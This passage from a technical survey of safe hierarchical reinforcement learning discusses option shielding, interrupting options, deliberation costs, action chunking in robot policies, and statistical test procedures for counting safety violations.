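| Large | Options, cost limit | Violations near zero | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, cost limit | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, reward penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single moves, step-level shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

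Only two baselines, the ones in the table, reliably reached the goal on the large map. The agent with the step-level shield had few violations but never solved the task, so its low count is weak evidence of how well it would avoid pedestrians on the way to the goal. The reward penalty also failed, with an average return of zero in preliminary runs for all six penalties tried between 0.1 and 1.

The stochastic map allows a fairer comparison, because every agent learned a nearly optimal route there. Choosing among options does not by itself explain the improvement, since the option agent with a cost limit had more violations than the agent with the step-level shield. But the step-level shield was at a disadvantage, because its rules count stopping as safe, and on this map the car may repeat its last move instead of stopping. The option critic learns from where the car ends up, so it can account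 for this. A step-level shield with better rules might have narrowed the gap.

In preliminary runs with three seeds, the option agent with the chosen cost limit committed 77 violations on the stochastic map and 773 on the large one. If the main runs were similar, the percentages imply that the agent still committed about 15 violations on the stochastic map and 130 on the large one with the online critic, and about one on the stochastic map with the pretrained critic.

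These counts may leave out the harm done during pretraining. Ascari and colleagues total the violations "over the whole run" of 500,000 steps, but do not say whether that includes collecting data to pretrain the critic. On the estimates above, pretraining would be worse overall than learning online if it caused more than about 14 uncounted violations on the stochastic map. A designer could use the rules to avoid some of these violations. When an action's safety is zero under the rules, the target is zero whatever the next state, so the agent can record the update without carrying out the action.

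The experiments assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. They also assume ready-made options, so they do not show how well the shield would work while the options are changing.

### When the theory recommends stopping an option

A shield that acts only when an option starts cannot use information that arrives later, for example when a person steps onto the route at the sixth step. The upper level could respond by reconsidering its choice while the option runs. Sutton and colleagues analysed this in 1999 under the name of *interruption*. At each step, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option, with V(s), the value of letting the policy over options choose again, and may stop the option if

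Q(s, o) < V(s)

They prove that, from any starting state, an agent that follows this rule never has a lower expected return than one that finishes every option. Its expected return is strictly higher from any state that may lead to an interruption. The proof starts with an agent that can interrupt only its current option and finishes every later one. This cannot lower the expected return, because the agent gives up the option only when choosing again is worth more. The same argument then applies to the next option, and so on.

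In one example, an agent crosses an open area with options that each lead to one of seven landmarks. The best route that visits each landmark in turn takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. The improvement takes little computation because planning with options already produces the values that the rule compares.

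The theorem's guarantee applies only to what the value includes. In another example from Sutton and colleagues, the task is to move a mass from position 0 to position 2 as quickly as possible. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1 and the other at position 2. Finishing both takes over 200 steps because the mass almost stops at position 1. With interruption, it passes position 1 at speed and arrives after 121 steps. If position 1 were a pedestrian crossing, stopping there would have been a safety measure, and interruption would have removed it while raising the return, as the theorem guarantees.

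Adding a penalty for harm to the reward does not fully solve this, because the theorem then guarantees only that the combined score does not fall. An agent can still cause more harm if it earns enough extra reward. A designer who wants a guarantee about harm alone can apply the rule to the risk ρ(s, o), the probability of ever reaching an error state, and stop an option when continuing is riskier than choosing again. The theorem holds for any fixed policy over options, including one trained only for reward, so these interruptions never increase the risk if the risk values are exact, though they may lower the return.

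### Comparing the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping

Suppose a robot is halfway through an option and has a 10% chance of a safety violation if it continues. If the best alternative has a 3% chance, the robot should stop the option and switch. But if the robot is on a narrow ramp and would have to turn around, the best alternative may have a 20% chance, so the robot should continue.

A rule that stops any option whose safety falls below 95% would be wrong on the ramp. Standing still also needs its own safety estimate, since a car that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that finishes changing lanes.

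The comparison should also include what happens after each option ends. If continuing on the ramp leads to a place where the next option is only 85% safe, the chance of getting through both safely is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. If the alternative, which is 80% safe, ends at a charging station where the robot can wait safely, it becomes the better choice.

Probabilistic Option Shielding already produces most of the numbers for this comparison, because its critic estimates how safe the rest of an option is from every state along the way. Ascari and colleagues use these estimates only to choose the next option, but a designer could check them at every step. This works only if the state includes the new danger. A critic that receives the robot's position but not the positions of nearby people cannot respond to someone stepping out.

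*DynoPlan* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) builds a response to people into the termination condition. A two-armed robot has to pick up a gear and place it on a peg while a person may come close. It has a fast option and a cautious option for bringing its arms together, and the chance that the fast one ends depends on how near the person is. The robot predicts where each option would lead over a number of steps and picks the one that brings the task closest to completion.

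This choice rule measures progress but has no term for harm, so safety depends on the individual options and when they end. Angelov and colleagues show that different options were active in different parts of the robot's movements when a person interfered. They do not report collisions or how quickly the robot changed options, so the experiment does not show how much the termination rule reduced the danger.

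### How a charge for switching prolongs commitment

Designers sometimes discourage an agent from switching options. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) introduced a *deliberation cost* η, a penalty the agent receives each time it switches. They argue that choosing an option takes more computation than following one, so a good option should let the agent make decisions less often.

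The simplest way for the agent to pay less is to keep each option running longer. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is

(1 − γκ) η

An option that always ends after one step incurs a penalty of η per step. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.11η per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9.

The charge also changes how the agent learns when to stop, because it adds a margin to the advantage of continuing in the option-critic's termination update:

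Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η

where Q and V now include future switching charges. In the earlier example with values of 30 for continuing and 32 for choosing again, a charge of η = 3 turns the advantage from −2 into +1, so the agent becomes more likely to continue an option that it values less than the alternative.

If that difference in value comes from a danger, η determines how much extra risk the agent accepts. For example, the robot can continue with 90% safety or switch to an option that is 97% safe. If a violation lowers the value by 100 and the options are otherwise equally good, continuing is worth 7 less than switching. With η = 5 the agent still learns to stop, but with η = 10 it learns to continue and accepts a 10% risk of a violation instead of 3%.

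A small margin can be useful even where safety matters. Harb and colleagues suggest that it can compensate for errors in the value estimates. For example, a robot approaching a pillar might be able to pass it on either side, with both routes about 95% safe. If each estimate moves up or down by a percentage point at every step, a robot that always switches to the higher one may keep changing direction until it hits the pillar. It would avoid this if it switched only when the other route's estimate was at least three points higher.

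A designer can keep this benefit without discouraging necessary stops by applying the deliberation cost only to ordinary changes of option and giving the safety check its own, smaller margin. Harb and colleagues did not test this separation in their Atari experiments. They found higher scores and options that were easier to interpret, but did not measure harm. Combining the deliberation cost with the Safe Option-Critic would not solve the problem, because Jain and colleagues' safety penalty does not affect the termination update.

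### Correcting actions inside a running option

An interruption ends the whole option, whereas a step-level shield can change one action and let the option continue. A step-level shield also protects against events that a check at the start can only count as part of an average risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a corridor on 2% of runs and the robot's option would always hit them. An accurate critic rates the option 98% safe, so a shield at the start will usually let it run. A step-level shield can block the move into the pedestrian's cell on the runs when someone is there.

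The check at the start is still needed for dangers that the agent must prepare for several steps ahead, provided the critic has learned about them. The two methods have different enough weaknesses to justify using both.

But changing an action also changes the option. In the four-room task, suppose a shield keeps replacing "right" with "down" near the stairwell. The agent may then drift through the lower hallway, where the option's termination probability is 1, so the option ends in the wrong room. If the upper level learned about the option without these corrections, its predictions of the option's reward, duration and end state are now wrong. The option may also break its contract with the options that follow it.

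Replacing a move with "stop" can keep an option from ending. If an option ends only at the next intersection and a pedestrian stays in the way, the robot waits until the episode ends, which takes up to 250 steps on Ascari and colleagues' stochastic map. Some of the vehicles that Ahmad and colleagues controlled with barrier constraints got stuck in a similar way. A designer can avoid this by ending the option after a set number of corrections in a row and letting the upper level choose again.

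The corrections also make the critic's old estimate obsolete, and it can become too low or too high. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe has about a 90% chance of finishing safely. If the step-level shield makes each step 99.8% safe, that chance rises to about 98%, and a shield at the start that still uses the old estimate allows the option too rarely. Detours reduce this gain. If they stretch the option to 40 steps, its chance of finishing safely is only about 92%, even though each step is safer than before.

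The recursive equation still applies if its intra-option policy includes the corrections. The designer should therefore install the step-level shield first, train the critic with it switched on, and measure again after any change to the shield. None of the LogiCity agents had a step-level shield inside its options, so those experiments do not show how well the combination works.

### What happens when robots act without looking again

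Recent robot experiments have measured how commitment affects reaction time and failure. Many use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually predict a *chunk*, a sequence of future actions, and the robot executes some or all of it before the model uses a new image.

A chunk is a fixed list of actions, equivalent to an option whose policy depends only on how many steps have passed. Executing a chunk is therefore a stricter commitment than executing an ordinary option, whose policy chooses each action based on the current state.

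The committed part typically lasts 0.5 to 2 seconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). The model takes 50–300 milliseconds per prediction, but the motors need new targets at least 50 times a second, so chunks let the robot keep moving while the model computes. If something disturbs the robot during a chunk, only the motor controllers respond. They push the robot toward the commanded position even when they shouldn't, for instance when a person's hand is in the way.

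*REACT* (2026) reports a test of reaction time in which a robot had to click a mouse when a signal on a screen turned green. The robot used a model called π0.5, which predicted 50 actions at a time. When the robot executed all 50 before using a new image, it took 1,505 milliseconds on average to react. When it executed only the first 10, it took 768 milliseconds. A person controlling the robot remotely took 705.

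The wait for the next image explains most of this difference. At about 30 actions per second, 50 actions last 1.67 seconds, so the average wait after a signal that appears at a random moment is about 0.83 seconds. With 10 actions, the average wait is 0.17 seconds. The expected saving is 0.67 seconds, and the measured saving was 0.74 seconds.

In another test, the robot had to pour rice and stop at the right level. When it executed all 50 actions, it succeeded in only 3% of trials because it reacted too late and poured too much. With 10 actions at a time, it succeeded in 33%.

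**Why looking more often can cause failures.** On six more general tasks with real robots, however, executing 10 actions instead of 50 before looking again cut the average success rate from 58.7% to 35.9%. Success at unscrewing a bottle cap fell to zero on both robots. *REACT* attributes such failures to abrupt changes between successive predictions, which made movements jerky and led to repeated attempts. Its proposed method keeps a plan of 50 actions and refines it with each new image before executing the next 10. This raised success to 64.8% on the general tasks and 63% on rice pouring, with a reaction time of 734 milliseconds. All these results come from a single base model, without repeated training runs.

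Another reason is that a policy may lack memory. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies that received only the last two images. These policies did best with chunks of intermediate length when they imitated people, but did best using a new image at or near every step when they imitated a programmed expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. People rely on things the images do not show, such as how long they have already paused, so a policy with two images often cannot tell which part of a movement it is in.

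In one of the resulting failures, a robot in a simulated kitchen was reaching for a light switch when it abruptly changed course towards a nearby knob and hit something. Policies with a longer memory needed to commit to fewer actions at a time. In a furniture assembly task with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received the last 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached a success rate of 93.2%. Policies that received two images reached at best 90.6%, when they executed six actions at a time.

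An options agent has an advantage here because it keeps track of which option is running and can compare continuing with switching. If a designer lets the agent reconsider at every step but leaves the running option out of the comparison, the agent may switch options partway, like the kitchen robot.

There is also a theoretical argument for longer chunks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep small errors from building up if the system is stable enough for those errors to fade without new observations. According to *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026), a short chunk may end while its error is still growing, whereas a longer one lasts until the error levels off. But Zeng and colleagues found that in their furniture task, accumulated errors mattered much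 less than the missing memory once they had at least 200 demonstrations.

The best length also depends on the situation. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) derives a best length from the errors at the joins between chunks and within them. In reinforcement learning, *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that choosing again after every action is not always best, even ignoring the computation this requires. These results concern task performance, so the safest length may be different.

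**Choosing when to replan.** *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that learns when to replan based on the task's progress. Using uncertainty as the trigger worked badly in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), where a robot had to pick a cube from a conveyor belt. One method ended a chunk early when the model's predicted actions varied widely. This method never did better than the best fixed chunk length, and it failed both when the belt was still and when it moved fast.

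Li and colleagues explain that predictions can vary because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image does not help. The predictions can also agree closely just before an object moves away. A designer should likewise decide whether to interrupt an option based on how much safer the alternative is, because a confident agent may still be in danger.

Timing also mattered. At 10 actions per chunk, robots that stood still while the model computed the next chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that kept moving succeeded in 60–75%. On the fast belt, raising the action rate from 20 to 30 per second increased the best method's success rate from 13% to 93%. At 5 cm per second, a cube moves 3.75 cm during 15 actions at the lower rate and 2.5 cm at the higher one. Each fast-belt success rate comes from only 15 trials, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

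A step-level shield needs its own sensor readings to protect a robot in the middle of a chunk. If the shield receives new data only when the model does, an arm moving at half a metre per second can travel half a metre during a one-second chunk before anything checks its path. A separate distance sensor could halt the arm sooner, but the designer would still have to consider the effects of halting, since liquid can keep flowing if the arm freezes while pouring.

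## Testing a hierarchical agent and reporting the result

Safeguards can interfere with each other, and several of their guarantees depend on estimates that may be wrong. A designer therefore has to test both the whole agent and each option separately. The whole agent may have a low violation count only because it avoided the task, or because its upper level avoided a faulty option.

### A test procedure

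This order finds faults in single options before the designer spends time on long tests of the whole agent.

1. Write down the safety rule, what counts as one violation and the highest acceptable rate, before seeing any results.
2. Test every option alone, from starting states spread over its whole initiation set.
3. Train the upper level and log every violation from the first primitive step, including any pretraining.
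4. Fix both levels, switch off exploration and test the whole agent on new episodes.
5. Save the states in which the upper level started each option during those episodes, and test the options again from those states.
6. Test the agent in conditions that force it to use the options it normally avoids.
7. After retraining an option, start again at step 2. After retraining only the upper level, repeat steps 3 to 6.

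If both levels learn together, step 2 has to wait until training ends.

### What to count, and in which phase

The violation rate is the number of unsafe primitive steps divided by all primitive steps, including those inside options. For each step, the log should contain the running option, the action the policy chose and the action the agent carried out, since the two actions differ when a shield intervenes. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the outcome should be attributed to the action the agent carried out, and warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. The results should therefore also include the number of corrections.

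A violation rate that is low per step can be high per episode. Ascari and colleagues chose an option agent with a cost limit as a baseline. In preliminary runs on LogiCity's large map, it averaged 773 violations in 500,000 steps, or 0.15% of steps. Each episode ended at the first violation, and the agent's final return corresponds to reaching the goal in about 100 steps. If all its episodes were about that long, there were about 5,000 episodes, and about 15% ended in a violation.

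Safety violations should be counted separately for pretraining, training and final behaviour, because an agent that is safe in one phase may be unsafe in another. Pretraining includes ITES's random warm-up and the data collection for Ascari and colleagues' pretrained critic. The Safe Option-Critic's visit counts cover only final behaviour.

### Comparing agents fairly

Two agents being compared should have the same number of environment steps. Ascari and colleagues did this and also matched the amount of experience behind each update. On the large map, the agents with options updated their policies after 512 options, and those with single moves after 2,048 moves, which suggests that an option lasted about four steps. If every agent had instead made 500,000 decisions, the agents with options would have taken about two million steps and had four times as long to cause harm as the others.

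Agents are harder to match when the comparison uses published scores. In the 2018 version of their paper, Jain and colleagues compare their Atari agents with single-level agents using scores from earlier papers, but they don't list how long each single-level agent had trained.

Agents trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation, so the designer should report computation separately. In the maze tasks, ITES took 24 hours to train and SafeDreamer took 72 for the same number of steps.

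Results should include task success alongside the violation count. When Ascari and colleagues tuned the cost limit on the large map, one setting led to only 206 violations, but the agent never reached the goal. For their baseline, they chose the setting with the fewest violations, 773, among the settings where the agent solved the task.

Dividing the average number of unsafe steps per episode by the success rate gives the number of unsafe steps per completed task. In the C-shaped maze of Gorbov and colleagues, the single-level agent PPOLAG averaged 41.2 unsafe steps per episode, about half the 83.6 of TD3L/R, another single-level agent. But PPOLAG succeeded in 20% of episodes and TD3L/R in 38%, so they took 206 and 220 unsafe steps per completed task. ITES took about 17. The measure is undefined for an agent that never succeeds, however few unsafe steps it takes.

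It also helps to count how many successful runs were free of violations. An agent that succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and commits a violation in 20 of the 100 may have anywhere from 60 to 80 successes without a violation.

### Testing options from the states where they really start

The first test of an option should cover its whole initiation set, especially the edges, because the boundary may be wrong if the agent learned the set. *RecoveryChaining* (2024) calls learning reliable initiation sets a major challenge in chaining skills. One earlier approach combines a pessimistic estimate of the set with an optimistic one. Researchers have tried such approaches mainly on navigation, so their reliability on tasks such as robotic manipulation is less certain.

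The second test starts from states that the trained upper level produces. In the doorway example, testing "go through the door" from a standstill would miss the collisions that happen when the robot arrives too fast from "cross the hall", so the saved state must include the robot's speed as well as its position. If the upper level calls an option several times in an episode, those starts may share the same conditions, so the designer should save only one of them.

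These starting states change whenever either level changes. If an option ends further to the left after retraining, the next option starts further to the left too, even if it wasn't retrained. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) describes hierarchical policies as non-stationary, meaning they keep changing as the levels learn. If only the upper level is retrained, the first test remains valid but the second does not.

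### How the upper level can hide a fault

Bista warns that a high-level policy can hide bugs in low-level skills and recommends testing those skills independently. For example, a delivery robot can reach the next floor by a ramp or a lift. Its "go up the ramp" skill hits the railing in 30% of runs, so the high-level policy has learned to take the lift and uses the ramp for only 1% of jobs. The robot therefore hits the railing in only 0.3% of jobs, and it has a 41% chance of getting through 299 test jobs without hitting it.

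When the lift breaks down, the accident rate rises to 30%, although neither level of the agent has changed. Twenty runs of the ramp option alone would have had a more than 99.9% chance of revealing its fault.

Some training methods encourage such workarounds. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), the upper level relabels subgoals that the lower level failed to reach. If it sets cell 10 as the subgoal and the robot always stops at cell 8, the record used for this update shows cell 8 as the subgoal and marks it as reached. The upper level can then learn useful subgoals before the lower level is competent, but that record omits the failure to reach cell 10.

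A second technique, *subgoal testing*, adds a penalty when the lower level cannot reach a subgoal within a set number of attempts. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* combines it with hindsight. The penalty trains the upper level to avoid subgoals the lower level cannot reach, so the agent's success rate may rise even if the lower level is no more capable than before.

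Both techniques concern subgoals the agent cannot reach, but an upper level that learns from safety costs can avoid a dangerous option in the same way. This behaviour is sensible and the designer may decide to keep it, but it is dangerous if nobody knows that the agent depends on it.

To find such dependencies, the designer can record how often the upper level calls each option and examine the rare ones closely. For example, closing the lift in a simulator would force the robot to use the ramp. Removing the safety terms from one level at a time, as Gorbov and colleagues did with ITES, shows how much each level contributes. If a step-level shield corrects actions inside the options, the designer should also test the options in simulation with the shield off, because the shield, like the upper level, can hide a fault.

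### How many runs are enough

Let p be the probability that a run contains at least one violation. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1%, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%, which is why 299 clean runs support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the required number of clean runs is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p when p is small.

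For a sequence of 20 options with a total limit of 1%, an equal share is 0.05% per option. Each option then needs 5,990 clean runs, or 119,800 for all 20. At one minute per run, testing a single option takes about 100 hours, so most designers would have to do this in a simulator and rely on its accuracy.

The 95% confidence applies to each option separately. A simple way to have 95% confidence in all 20 conclusions together is to test each option at 99.75% confidence, which takes 11,980 clean runs.

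A designer who needs to limit only the total violation rate for one fixed sequence needs far fewer runs. If the 20 options' rates added up to 1%, testing each option 300 times would produce three violations on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So 6,000 runs without a violation, 300 per option, support the 1% limit on the total. Running the whole sequence 299 times takes about the same effort and also tests how the options work together. But neither test shows that every option's rate is below 0.05%, which matters if the upper level can choose its own sequence and might run the least safe option 20 times.

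The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their starting states and surroundings are typical of those the agent will meet in use. It also assumes that the agent does not learn between runs and that the designer can detect every violation. Counting 299 steps of one run as 299 tests would be wrong, because a faulty sensor could affect all of them.

The result also applies only to the agent tested, not to the method that trained it. If five training runs all produce a safe agent, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe one, at 95% confidence.

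A good option can fail the test by chance. If its true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of 299 clean runs. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

### What changes if violations occur

A designer can decide in advance to allow a few violations and do more runs. To support a rate below 1%, the test needs 473 runs if it allows one violation, 628 if it allows two and 1,049 if it allows five. To support a rate below 0.05%, allowing one violation instead of none raises the number of runs from 5,990 to about 9,500.

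The designer must choose the test plan before running it. Suppose the plan requires 299 clean runs, but after a single violation the designer extends the test to 473 runs. An option with a true violation rate of exactly 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Retraining the option to fix the fault creates a new option, so the earlier runs no longer count.

If the test is already over, the designer can calculate an upper limit from the number of violations k. It is the value of p at which k or fewer violations in n runs would have a probability of 5%:

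Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. In the image-based labyrinth, CoSHRL exceeded a cost limit of zero in 2 of 100 runs. The upper limit on its true rate is about 6.2%, or about three times the observed rate. For 6 violations in 100 runs, the upper limit is about 11.5%.

Results should include counts as well as percentages. In the maze with random costs, the CoSHRL paper describes averages over 100 runs but reports that 30.5% of SORB's runs exceeded the limit. A single set of 100 runs cannot produce that percentage, so readers cannot tell how uncertain it is.

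The designer should calculate the violation rate per step separately for each run and use the spread between runs to judge the uncertainty. If the runs differ in length, longer runs should count for more in the average.

### Which benchmarks researchers have used

Safety Gym is an established benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, but its tasks test only part of what a hierarchy does. In the versions Gorbov and colleagues used, each step in a hazardous zone has a cost of 1. They recorded reward, cost per episode and cost rate. The robot can push a vase without cost, so a designer who cares about vases would have to add a rule.

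An efficient robot reaches a Safety Gym goal in 100 to 200 steps. With a subgoal every 10 steps, that takes 10 to 20 upper-level decisions. Gorbov and colleagues consider a single-level policy sufficient there, so they built longer tasks. Their mazes allow 500 steps with a subgoal every 20, or 25 decisions. SafePusher has only 100 steps and therefore five decisions. They class it as a long task too, because the arm is hard to control, but it is a weak test of how a long series of choices combines.

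LogiCity allows up to 800 steps on the large map. Ascari and colleagues recorded the running total of violations and the discounted return. They suggest CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, as a next step.

The researchers tested CoSHRL in mazes and a labyrinth with hazards that the agent can cross. They recorded success, path length, cost per run and the share of runs over the cost limit. They built the labyrinth because they found no existing image-based environment with safety constraints.

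Jain and colleagues mainly recorded returns and game scores. They also used CartPole, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pole up. The return therefore shows how long the agent avoided failure, which makes it closer to a safety measure than an Atari score, but CartPole has no separate safety cost.

Researchers often built or modified their own tasks, so violation rates from different studies are not comparable. Their main measures also describe the whole agent rather than its individual options. A benchmark for hierarchical agents should record the violations under each option and the states in which that option started.

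The table compares the designs of the main studies.

| Study | Environment | Source of options | Phase in which harm was counted | Guarantee claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Grid, puddle world, CartPole, Atari | Learned together with the upper level | Final policy, in the grid | None on violations |
| Ascari and colleagues | LogiCity | Four, supplied by the designer | Training | The exact safety equation has one solution |
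| Gorbov and colleagues | Mazes, robot arm, Safety Gym, CarRun | Subgoals, with both levels learned | Final policy, plus a cost rate | None; budget checked by experiment |
| CoSHRL | Mazes, image-based labyrinth | Short trips, learned before the search | Final agent | Planned routes within the limit if estimates are accurate |
| Neary and colleagues | Labyrinth | Trained to meet contracts | Tests of each option | Minimum task success if every contract holds |
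| Ahmad and colleagues | Five traffic scenes | Five driving manoeuvres with a trained controller | Final agent | Safe while all barrier constraints hold |
| Xiong and colleagues | Three maps with hazards | Targets, with a lower level trained away from hazards | Final agent | Safe if the learned function is correct |
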